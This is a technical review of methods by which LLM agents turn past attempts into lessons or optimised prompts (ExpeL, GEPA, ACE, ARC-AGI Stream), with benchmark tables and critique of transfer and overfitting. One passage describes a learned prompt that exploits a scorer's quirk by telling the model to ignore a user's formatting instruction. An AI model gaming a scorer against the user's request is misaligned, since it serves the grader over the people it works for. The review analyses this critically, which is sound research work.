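The researchers also tested whether the rules learned from HotpotQA could help on another benchmark, FEVER, in which an agent uses Wikipedia to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. GPT-4 first rewrote the rules as a short paragraph for the new task, guided by a few worked FEVER examples. The agent had no stored attempts at FEVER cases, so any gain had to come from the paragraph.

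| Agent | FEVER, % correct |
|---|---|
| ReAct, no transferred lessons | 63 |
| Lessons rewritten without FEVER examples | 65 |
| Lessons rewritten with FEVER examples | 70 |

The gain is seven points when GPT-4 is given examples from the new task while rewriting the rules, but only two when it isn't, and the score without examples has a standard error of 1.7. GPT-4 might have written equally good advice from the examples alone, without any experience of HotpotQA, but the researchers did not test this. The two benchmarks also share a Wikipedia search tool, and much of the transferred paragraph is about how to word a search and what to do when it fails. This is therefore transfer to a new kind of question within a familiar environment.

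### When Reflexion's notes made the rules worse

ExpeL uses Reflexion to gather attempts but normally leaves Reflexion's notes out of what GPT-4 reads. The researchers also tried including the notes, which gave GPT-4 an explanation of each failure as well as the attempts, and one might expect this to help.

| Source of the rules | HotpotQA, % solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 28 |
| Attempts and Reflexion's notes, read by GPT-4 | 29 |
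| Attempts, read by GPT-3.5 | 32 |
| Rules written by the researchers | 32 |
| Attempts, read by GPT-4 | 39 |

The score fell from 39 to 29, almost to the level of an agent with no memory. It was also slightly below the 31 that the agent reached with similar old attempts and no rules. If the agent in this test still had those attempts, as the description implies, the rules had become useless or mildly harmful.

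The researchers suggest that some reflections contained hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) that misled GPT-4. They did not count how many reflections were false. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since a drop of ten questions out of 100 would be about one and a half standard errors if the two runs were independent.

An example from another paper, *MAR* (2025), makes the explanation plausible. In one HumanEval problem, a function called "double the difference" should add up the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the Reflexion agent wrote that the function was supposed to double the difference between the elements, apparently guessing from the name, and rewrote the program to match. A rule drawn from that note would be based on a misunderstanding of the task.

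Reflections can also be true but uninformative. Dixit and colleagues read old Reflexion logs from WebShop and found that 121 of 218 reflections on persistent failures described what had gone wrong, such as clicking the wrong item, but not which requirement the item had missed. They warn that a false diagnosis would do more damage in a system like ExpeL, where it could become a rule for every later case. They did not test this on ExpeL, though the drop from 39 to 29 is consistent with their warning.

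In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of reflections directly. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts in six environments and labelled where the important mistakes occurred and why. They tested whether GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B could notice a problem, find the steps where it happened and explain its cause. Both models noticed a problem in about 94% of the attempts, but passed all three tests in fewer than 30%. These models are stronger than GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5's reflections in 2023 were probably no better.

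In a further experiment, agents faced a situation where they could repeat an earlier kind of mistake. They avoided it 48.5% of the time when the model had diagnosed the earlier mistake fully and correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Finding the right steps alone was associated with slightly worse results. This is a correlation, and some mistakes may be easier both to explain and to avoid. Still, if most reflections contain at least one error and only the fully correct ones help, it would have been reasonable for GPT-4 to ignore the notes it received.

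ExpeL's result has other possible explanations. Reflexion's notes are plans for another attempt at one question, so even true notes may have led GPT-4 to focus on the particulars of that question. In addition, GPT-3.5 wrote the notes, while GPT-4 could read the attempts directly and could assess them better. Adding a weaker model's assessments to evidence a stronger model already has is a poor test of whether reflection is useful in general. Having GPT-4 write both the reflections and the rules would have separated these explanations.

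*MetaReflection* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) came close to running that version. GPT-4 reflects on its failures in batches of four cases, then turns the reflections into general instructions. In one example, advice to add a person's profession to a search and advice to add a film's release date become a single instruction to add identifying details to any search. The program tests each new set of instructions on the current batch and five other cases, and keeps it only if the results improve.

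On 80 new HotpotQA questions, a ReAct agent solved 35.0% with these instructions and 19.6% without them. Gupta and colleagues had selected questions that the agent usually failed but could solve after reflecting, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample. They also did not test instructions built without reflections. Still, the result shows that reflections can be turned into lessons that carry over to new questions, at least when a strong model writes the lessons and a program discards changes that don't help.

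*Hippo* (2026) provides the missing comparison, using a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agent writes reflections on its attempts. The system then builds more general lessons by comparing attempts and checking the results against what it has already stored. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on WebArena's simulated websites and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

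| What the agent could use | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections, without further processing | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| Lessons built from attempts, without reflections | 68.7 | 85.6 |
| Lessons built from attempts and reflections | 72.9 | 88.5 |

Here reflections improved the lessons, by four points on one benchmark and three on the other. ExpeL's result therefore does not hold for every system, most likely because its reflector was too weak. But the reflections did worst when the agent used them directly on other tasks, which fits the view that they need rewriting before they can transfer.

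A further test in *Hippo* supports ExpeL's practice of comparing attempts. The score on WebArena was 70.1% with lessons drawn from comparing attempts and 61.3% with separate summaries of each attempt. The two methods may have stored different amounts of text, though, so comparing attempts may not account for the whole difference.

### First per case, then per task family

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Beyond Outcome Feedback* that lessons from single cases "may contain instance-specific details that limit their transferability". Their successor system, TQG-Exp, therefore writes a lesson for each case first and later combines several of these into lessons for the whole task family. It keeps lessons at both levels and tests them as it goes.

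For each training case, the agent makes four attempts without any lessons and four with lessons from other cases in the same family. A program then scores how well each attempt went:

loss = (1 − *y*) + (1 − *Q*)

Here *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *Q* measures the quality of the process and lies between 0 and 1:

*Q* = exp(−(length + invalid + loops + early error))

The four penalties are for exceeding the average length for that case, the share of actions that the environment rejects, the share of steps spent in repeated loops, and making the first error early. In an invented example, a successful attempt of average length has 20 actions, two of them invalid, the first at step 5. The penalties are 0 for length, 0.1 for invalid actions, 0 for loops and 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 for the early error. *Q* is then exp(−0.85), or about 0.43, and the loss is about 0.57, compared with 0 for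 a success with no penalties.

The model next compares the best success with one mild and one severe failure from the attempts without lessons, and writes up to three pieces of advice in the order the agent will need them. When it has such advice for at least four different cases in a family, or enough poor attempts have accumulated, it looks for what they have in common and writes up to three lessons for the family. It then decides whether to add each new lesson to the memory, merge it with an existing lesson, use it to correct an existing lesson, or discard it.

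These operations resemble ExpeL's, but TQG-Exp supplements a model's opinion of a lesson with a measurement. It subtracts the loss with lessons from the loss without them and uses the difference to update a running estimate of how useful those lessons are. Because the agent never receives a case's own lessons during this comparison, the estimate is a version of the carry-over gain. Lessons are more likely to reach the prompt if they have higher estimates or if their subject is closer to the new case. The estimate is rough because the agent uses several lessons at once and the program cannot separate their effects.

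The table gives the average success rates of two lightweight models on ALFWorld, over three independent attempts per case. MemRL, a rival system, stores complete attempts and learns which ones are useful.

| Memory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, familiar rooms | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, new rooms | Qwen3.5-Flash, familiar rooms | Qwen3.5-Flash, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 74.9 | 65.0 | 70.4 |
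| MemRL | 90.0 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| TQG-Exp without family lessons | 93.6 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| TQG-Exp | 96.2 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 89.1 |

TQG-Exp raised success in new rooms by 16 to 19 points over no memory. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was only half a point ahead of MemRL in new rooms, but it used about 49,000 tokens per attempt compared with MemRL's 125,000. On WebShop, the same model went from 42.3% without memory to 79.7% with TQG-Exp. Training takes a lot of computation, since ten passes over 100 cases with eight attempts each come to 8,000 attempts.

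Lessons for the whole family contributed less than the argument for them suggests. Removing them lowered success by 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points, and the smallest drop, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in new rooms, was about five attempts out of 402. The agent still had its lessons from single cases and its examples of successful attempts, which may have contained much of the same information. It isn't clear how well family lessons would work alone, because Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

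The way the system chose lessons mattered more. In a version without the example attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 89.8% of the time in new rooms. Its success rate fell to 79.4% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the detailed loss with a simple record of success or failure. When the program ignored usefulness and picked lessons by similarity alone, the rate was 83.1%. For this model, a rough estimate of which lessons help was worse than none, though the other model did better with the rough estimate.

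The lessons from single cases may also be less case-bound than their name implies. One lesson, from a task of heating a mug and putting it in a coffee machine, is to look on countertops first, close the microwave before giving the command to heat, and remember to place the mug at the end. It doesn't specify which countertop held the mug. The program had retrieved this lesson 37 times, each time for a case other than the one that produced it. The corresponding family lesson applies to any object and any destination, and includes a check that the object has left the agent's hands.

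## GEPA and ACE: lessons written into a shared prompt

ExpNote and TQG-Exp have to pick a few stored lessons for each new case and can pick the wrong ones. A simpler arrangement is to write the lessons into one instruction that the model receives for every case.

GEPA and ACE build such a shared instruction automatically. GEPA rewrites the whole prompt and keeps a new version only if it scores better on a set of cases. ACE adds short entries to a list without testing each one.

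### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA, which is short for Genetic-Pareto, comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of cases and a scoring function. The function returns a number and, where possible, an explanation in words, such as a compiler's error message. The program divides the cases into a feedback set, which the reflector can read, and a validation set, which only produces scores. It then repeats five steps:

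1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. It runs this prompt on three random cases from the feedback set and records the trajectories, scores and explanations.
3. The reflector reads the record and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. The program runs the new version on the same three cases and discards it unless the average score has risen.
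5. If the new version survives, it joins the pool, and the program scores it on every validation case.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If a system has several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for answering, GEPA revises them in turn.

In step 1, the program notes which prompts score highest on each validation case. It drops a prompt if another scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, with a probability proportional to the number of cases on which that prompt is best. A prompt with a poor average can therefore still be chosen for revision if it handles some unusual cases well. In a test on four benchmarks, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the prompt with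 the best average.

### Three failures and two new lines

A prompt printed by Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, shows what gets through this kind of selection. They ran a search modelled on GEPA on HotpotQA questions. The model saw only three of the ten paragraphs that come with each question, so a fact it needed could be missing. The final prompt covers several situations in which the model might wrongly answer "Not mentioned". Suppose that one batch contained three such failures:

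- A question asks who directed the film about Morrie Schwartz. The text mentions Schwartz but not the director.
- A question asks when a medieval king reigned. The text names the king but gives no dates.
- A question asks whether two people have something in common. The text covers only one of them.

One line in the prompt tells the model never to answer "Not mentioned" about a famous person or film if the missing fact is common knowledge. This line applies to all three failures. Another line gives "Mick Jackson" as the correct spelling of the director's name, which helps only with the first failure. The scores below are invented to show how each test would treat these lines.

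| Lines added to the prompt | Solved in the batch of 3 | Solved among 150 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56 |
| Mick Jackson only | 1 | 56 |
| Common knowledge only | 2 | 66 |
| Both | 3 | 66 |

All three new versions pass the test on the batch, because solving one case out of three is already an improvement. On the larger set, the Mick Jackson line can add almost nothing to the average score, since none of the other 150 questions is about that film. A general rule can raise that average by several points.

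But the program scores whole prompts, not single lines. The last two versions tie on the larger set, so a useless line can stay in the prompt if a useful one comes with it. This is probably why the real prompt contains both.

An edit can also pass the small test by luck. If the old prompt would solve each failed case one time in five on a plain retry, it has a 49% chance of solving at least one of three. About half of all useless edits tested on three failed cases would therefore pass, so the validation set is the more important of the two tests.

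Even the general line, like ExpeL's advice to guess, could do harm outside the benchmark. It would make answers worse for a user who wanted them based only on the supplied text.

### GEPA's results on unseen cases

Agrawal and colleagues tested the final prompts on cases that neither the reflector nor the selection step had used, so the scores measure carry-over gain. They compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier program that searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples. For Qwen3 8B, they also compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

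| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini, start | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Qwen3 8B, start | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

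In HoVer, the system has to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. In PUPA, it has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. IFBench tests whether a response follows exact instructions, such as mentioning a word three times.

GEPA raised the average by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 9.6 for Qwen3 8B. GRPO raised it by 3.7 points after 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA used most of its attempts to check whether lessons carry over, by scoring prompts on validation cases, rather than to learn from failures.

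Each figure is a single score, with no spread reported across repeated searches. The test sets for HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench have about 300 cases each, so the standard error of a score is roughly three points. With that error, the gain on HotpotQA is clear but the gains on IFBench are uncertain. The model attempted each AIME 2025 problem five times, but there are only 30 problems, so a difference of ten points is equivalent to three problems.

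Part of GEPA's gain on HotpotQA came from fixing an incomplete prompt. The starting prompt for the second search was one sentence instructing the model to produce a query from a question and a summary, with no instruction to look for what the first search had missed. GEPA's reflector derived this requirement from training cases, with feedback that listed the articles still to be found, whereas researchers had supplied the requirement missing from Self-Refine's first prompt for constrained generation.

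Its new prompt also has traces of those cases. One line contains the general advice that if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should target the region. The example that follows, "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", is left over from one question.

IFBench is the hardest test of transfer in the table, because its test instructions are of types that appear in neither the training nor the validation cases. GEPA gained only 4.9 and 1.7 points there. A variant that combines parts of different prompts from the pool lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9 to 28.2, a clear case of negative transfer. The program had chosen that version for its validation score, so a validation set helps screen out lessons that don't transfer only if it resembles the later cases.

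Prompts can also transfer to another model. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts they had developed with Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points. They tested it on the same kinds of task they had used to develop the prompts.

### What the reflector reads and what it writes

GEPA draws its three cases without regard to the current prompt's weaknesses. *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that these cases determine which lessons can go into the next revision. GEPA's instructions to the reflector also call for any general strategy in the cases and all "niche and domain specific factual information", because the model may not have those facts later. The request for facts could easily fill a prompt with case-bound material.

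Zhou and Cheng examined both choices. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered the questions and wrote the reflections. In each of 20 rounds, the model answered 20 training cases using the current prompt, then wrote five new prompts, each usually based on three of those cases. The best new prompt was tested on a validation set if it beat the old prompt on the cases it was based on. Zhou and Cheng ran one search for each of nine strategies on each of five datasets, then scored every final prompt three times on unseen cases.

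Two of the strategies differed only in what the reflector was supposed to write. In one, it could describe the procedure, the checks to make and the answer format, but had to leave out facts and formulas from the cases. It had to write so that a reader could not tell whether the cases came from organic chemistry or number theory. In the other, it also had to include the subject matter. The table shows the change in score on unseen cases, in percentage points.

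| Dataset | Procedure only | Procedure and subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | +10.5 | +12.9 |
| OlympiadBench | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| GPQA | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| HotpotQA | −0.2 | +6.0 |
| IFBench | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Average | +3.7 | +4.6 |

OlympiadBench contains competition mathematics, and GPQA graduate-level science questions. Including subject matter in the prompt helped on two datasets and hurt on three, and most of its small average advantage comes from HotpotQA. On that dataset, the procedure-only search never found a prompt that beat the starting one, so the comparison is between a revised prompt and an unrevised one.

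The HotpotQA gain may not come from subject matter. The line about common knowledge, probably the most useful in that prompt, describes a procedure. A strategy with no instruction either way about subject matter did slightly better, at 45.3% compared with 43.6%.

The facts in the other prompts are mostly true but narrow. The GPQA prompt includes a rule about combining quantum states and another about how a particular ring of atoms opens. Unlike the position of a lamp, both rules apply beyond a single case, but they would help with few of the unseen questions.

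The differences are also small compared with the noise. On GPQA, the unchanged prompt scored 65.3% in one set of evaluations and 66.4% in another. A second search could also end with a different prompt.

Reflectors that read only failures produced the largest average gain, 8.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a random mix of failures and successes. Most of that gain came from LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Zhou and Cheng suggest that failures may have led to better reasoning procedures, but the new prompt points to answer formatting as the cause. Some of the questions instruct the model to write its chosen letter five times, and the scoring program apparently marked "EEEEE" wrong when the answer was E. The new prompt instructs the model to ignore that instruction. This lesson carries over to other cases with the same scorer, but it doesn't improve the model's mathematics,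 and it would produce the wrong format for a user who wanted five letters.

In another strategy, the reflector read no cases and wrote new prompts from only the task description and the current prompt. The program then tested them on three cases as usual. The average gain was 4.5 points, slightly more than when the reflector read a random mix of cases. Without the test, the gain was only 1.4 points. For this small model, selecting prompts by testing them seems to have mattered at least as much as reflection. When LiveBench-Math is excluded, the tested prompts written without cases gained an average of 2.5 points, and the prompts based on failures gained 1.5.

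### Dynamic Cheatsheet and the collapse of stored notes

GEPA finishes its prompt before the real work starts. An agent can also keep a shared set of notes and update it as it goes, as Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) did in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*. In the basic version, the model answers case *x*ᵢ with the notes *M*ᵢ in its prompt, then rewrites the notes:

*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

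Gen, which answers, and Cur, which edits the notes, are the same model with different prompts. Unlike in Reflexion, the case changes every time, so the notes can help only if they carry over to new cases. The model gets no feedback on whether its answers were right.

The best result came from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with better instructions but no notes, and 99% with notes and a lookup of similar past cases. Early on, it wrote a short program that tries every combination and reused it from then on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stored such a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

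Notes helped less where cases have less in common. On engineering questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 53.2% with the plain prompt to 44.0% or 51.2% with notes, depending on the version. Some of the gains elsewhere came from the instructions rather than the notes. On 133 AIME problems, the instructions alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 6.7% to 30.1%, and adding notes raised it to 40.6% at best.

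The model can lose old notes in the editing step, because it has to copy them out again each time to keep them. Suzgun and colleagues saw the model write remarks such as "Previous content [...] preserved" in place of the content, which was then lost.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded an example of what they call context collapse in AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, music and payments. After 60 updates, the agent's notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes. This is one incident in one run, but any system in which a model rewrites all its notes at every step runs the same risk.

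### ACE: adding entries without rewriting the rest

Zhang and colleagues responded by building ACE, a system in which the model no longer rewrites the prompt. ACE divides the work among three roles, and the same model fills all three in the main experiments. The generator attempts a case. The reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, then takes up to five rounds to work out what helped or went wrong. The curator turns this into a few new entries for a list called a playbook.

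Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. An ordinary program, not a language model, adds new entries, updates the counters, and merges entries that have nearly the same meaning. Old advice therefore stays word for word unless there is a specific reason to change it.

Zhang and colleagues also argue against keeping prompts short, as GEPA does. They argue that repeated optimisation tends to produce brief, generic advice that leaves out details about tools and common errors, and that a model can pick out the relevant items from a long list. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1's results on unseen cases after each system had learned from a separate training set. FiNER tests labelling figures in financial reports with one of 139 types, and Formula tests financial calculations.

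| Percentage correct | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned context | 63.7 | 41.5 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Worked examples | 64.3 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| GEPA | 64.9 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, with correct training answers | 76.2 | 57.3 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, without them | 75.0 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

ACE did best on all four. Its largest gain, 18 points on Formula, fits the argument for detail, since the calculations depend on many specific rules. On medical diagnosis questions, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached 76.4%. ACE and GEPA were almost level on writing database queries, at 52.9% and 52.2%. Zhang and colleagues accept that HotpotQA often needs only brief advice. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system that also learns how to organise its notes. These ranged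 from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so the right length seems to vary.

The separate entries account for much of ACE's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues had the model rewrite the whole context instead, it scored 67.3% on normal AppWorld tasks, compared with 76.2% with separate entries and 63.7% with no learned context.

ACE has no equivalent of GEPA's validation test. It writes entries after each case, and its counters record only how the generator rated them. The system still tolerated a fair number of bad lessons when Zhang and colleagues replaced the reflector at regular intervals with one that gave deliberately harmful advice. On FiNER, accuracy was 76.1% when they did this at every fifth step, compared with 70.7% with no learned context. It fell below that level, to 66.7%, only when every reflection was harmful. The long list may dilute a bad entry, or the model may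 recognise the entry as bad and ignore it.

### Overfitting to the scored cases

A prompt overfits when it suits the cases used to develop it better than new ones. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, looked for overfitting in an agent that searches documents and writes a report with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the reflector was GPT-5.5. GEPA had 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the test had 500 tasks on 254 topics that appeared in neither set. Wrong answers scored 0, and the rest scored from 0 to 1 according to how well the sources supported the claims.

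In the first search, the score on the validation tasks rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. Two further searches also produced significant gains, and the average gain across all three was 0.107. The lessons carried over, but the validation score in the first search overstated their value by a factor of about two and a half. The new prompts raised scores on 287 of the 500 tasks and lowered them on 147.

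Nearly half the words in the winning prompts were answers to training questions. Like the Mick Jackson line, these answers did not help. Lumer and colleagues found that they did not raise the score even on the questions they came from, because the score depended mainly on citations and an agent that already had the answer still needed to find a source for it. The researchers attribute the gap to selection rather than to these answers. When a program picks the best of seven versions on 24 tasks with a noisy scorer, the winner is partly the luckiest version, and its luck does not carry over to new tasks.

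Zhou and Cheng's results show the same pattern with larger validation sets. On IFBench, the average gain was 10.7 points on the validation cases and 2.9 on the unseen ones. On GPQA, scores rose by 4.9 points on the validation cases but fell by 1.7 on the unseen ones. On the two mathematics datasets, however, the unseen cases improved more than the validation cases.

*MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse outcome for GEPA, whose prompts scored 34.0% with 30 training cases, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. *MAGE* attributes this to overfitting on a small set. Advice that was merely useless on new cases would have left the score about the same, so some of the advice in these prompts must have been harmful.

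Zhang and colleagues print an optimised AppWorld prompt that contains such advice. Its instructions for splitting bills are to find the roommates in the phone's contacts and divide the total by their number plus one, which is sound for any bill, and then to label the payment request "I paid for cable bill." Its example for sorting files by date is to move March files to a folder called Rome and April files to one called Santorini. An agent that copied the label or folder names literally would mislabel an electricity bill or put files in the wrong folder.

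The form of the feedback also affects what carries over. Lumer and colleagues normally gave the reflector a separate comment on each aspect of the citations. When they replaced the comments with a single overall score, the resulting prompts did worse on new topics than the starting prompt. This supports Shinn and colleagues' argument for verbal feedback over scores, with evidence from new cases. However, the advice was not hard to find, since a hand-written version of it produced most of the same gain.

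All of these methods need a reliable way to judge attempts on cases like those they will face later. GEPA needs scores for every candidate prompt. ACE can learn without correct answers in AppWorld, where failed code produces error messages, but labelling financial figures in FiNER produces no such signal. When ACE learned from FiNER cases as it worked through them, without the correct labels, its accuracy was 67.3%, more than three points lower than with no learned context.

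## ARC-AGI Stream: what happens when lessons are rewritten again and again

The collapse on AppWorld of notes written in the style of ACE's predecessor was a single incident. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons generally get worse as a model keeps rewriting them in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They call turning attempts into lessons "consolidation". In their cleanest tests, the model learned only from correct solutions, so mistakes in the attempts could not have caused the harm.

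### Puzzles from six known families

ARC-AGI puzzles show pairs of small grids of coloured cells. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For ARC-AGI Stream, Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles of this type from two parts. The family determines which objects in the grid the rule affects, and the skill determines what happens to them, such as recolouring, shifting or hollowing out. The six families select:

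- objects of a particular colour
- the largest object or objects
- all objects or none, depending on the colour of the upper-left cell
- objects with the most common shape
- objects inside a hollow frame
- objects in one half of a two-part input

The model answers each puzzle with a program that has to produce the right output grids. The researchers know which family each puzzle belongs to, so they can see when a model writes one lesson from puzzles with different rules.

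The memory has one store for solved puzzles with their programs and another for lessons. Under forced consolidation, the model must turn every new batch into lessons, and the solved puzzles do not stay in memory. Under free choice, it can keep a solved puzzle as it is, delete it or consolidate it. In the raw-attempts regime, it can keep or delete solved puzzles but cannot write lessons.

### Nineteen puzzles the model had already solved

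GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and tried the same 19 again. With lessons from a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved at least 18. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

Zhang and colleagues give the failure rate as 54% in their abstract and 46% in the body of the paper. Zhang writes both "drops to 54 %" and "fails on 54 %" on a web page about the study, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*. The model solved ten of the 19 puzzles (52.6%) and failed nine (47%), so the 54% is roughly the share it still solved.

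In a run with the same design, memory held a single lesson after ten rounds over 19 puzzles from all six families. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. On a new puzzle, where the rule was to erase every object of one colour, GPT-5.4 passed all ten test grids without memory. With the lesson, it wrote a program that followed the frame procedure and passed none of them.

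The gap was smaller when Zhang and colleagues repeated the 19-puzzle test ten times. The model averaged 70.0% after a single pass and 55.8% after updates one puzzle at a time, with standard deviations of seven to eight points, so a single pass looks less harmless than it did at first. The drop from 100% may exaggerate the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved, and it may have solved some of them by luck.

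A larger test makes luck more likely. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least half the time without memory.

| GPT-5.4, ten runs on 33 puzzles | Average solved per run | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one pass | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

If the original 19 are among these 33, and the model could always solve them without memory, the first average should be at least 79%.

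The lessons still did real harm. After one pass the average had hardly changed, but the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, compared with at most 63% without memory. The first lessons made the model more reliable on most puzzles but kept it from solving the rest. By the tenth pass it had lost the extra reliability too, and it solved the 20 puzzles it could still manage about 64% of the time.

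### More experience and lower scores

The same rise and fall appeared on other benchmarks. On WebShop, Zhang and colleagues used Agent Workflow Memory, a system that turns past attempts into step-by-step workflows. The agent succeeded on 64% of 50 new requests with workflows drawn from 8 examples, but on 20% with workflows drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100 updates.

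Stronger models had the same problem. In another test on ARC-AGI Stream, four of them ran inside a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
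| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues describe all four models as falling to or below their scores without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own. Each model's best score is also the highest of several noisy measurements, so part of each decline is due to chance. At its peak, GPT-5.5 solved only one more puzzle than it did without memory. The 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by chance.

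This caution applies to a broader test of seven memory systems, each of which ended below its best score in at least one setting. Noise alone would produce that result even if a system's underlying performance stayed flat. But some of the drops were far too large to be noise, such as ACE's 50-point drop on AppWorld with GPT-5.4 mini.

Prompt length does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers padded the prompt with unsolved puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 lost less than four points. They also used GEPA to search for a prompt that would improve GPT-5.4's score despite its degraded lessons. The score rose from 47.9% to 66.3% with a prompt that told the model to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint".

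### How a lesson goes wrong

Before a model can write a lesson about several cases, it has to decide which ones belong together, and it can group unlike cases. Under forced consolidation, GPT-5.4 wrote one lesson that started from puzzles where the solver keeps the objects inside a frame. It then added instructions to look outside the frame for an object of the same shape and mark the centre of the inner object with the outer one's colour. Comparing shapes belongs to the common-shape family, and the colour mark seems to come from the family with the upper-left marker, but no family in the stream combines them.

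GPT-5.4 can tell the six families apart if it has enough time. When it had free choice, it kept solved examples of all six, but only after 568 puzzles. Forced consolidation made it write lessons long before then.

Rewriting a lesson can preserve its advice but drop the conditions under which it holds. For example, a ScienceWorld lesson recommends a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance. This works for boiling but not for freezing, which is also a change of state.

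The clearest example comes from ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons from 768 successful attempts and GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the list 200 times as new attempts arrived. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons contained the instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", which helps only when the goal is to examine an object under a lamp, as in 8 of the 48 test cases. The list had also lost the useful distinction that an agent can cool or clean an object while holding it but needs more steps to heat it. Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of the 48 cases with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 with none. A stronger model might have done less damage when rewriting the list.

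ExpeL's vote counts did not prevent this kind of drift. In one ALFWorld run by Zhang and colleagues, the top rule began as specific advice for goals of the form "examine X with Y". After 200 updates it had become advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which an agent would do anyway. Its count had risen from 28 to 99 because every edit added a vote, even one that replaced the original idea.

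A workflow can also lack a stopping condition. One WebShop workflow had the agent keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". Removing only that workflow, out of eight, reduced GPT-5.4 mini's page turns from 421 to 181 and raised its successes from 7 to 14 out of 50. Each setup was run only once, so the change in page turns is firmer evidence than the change in successes.

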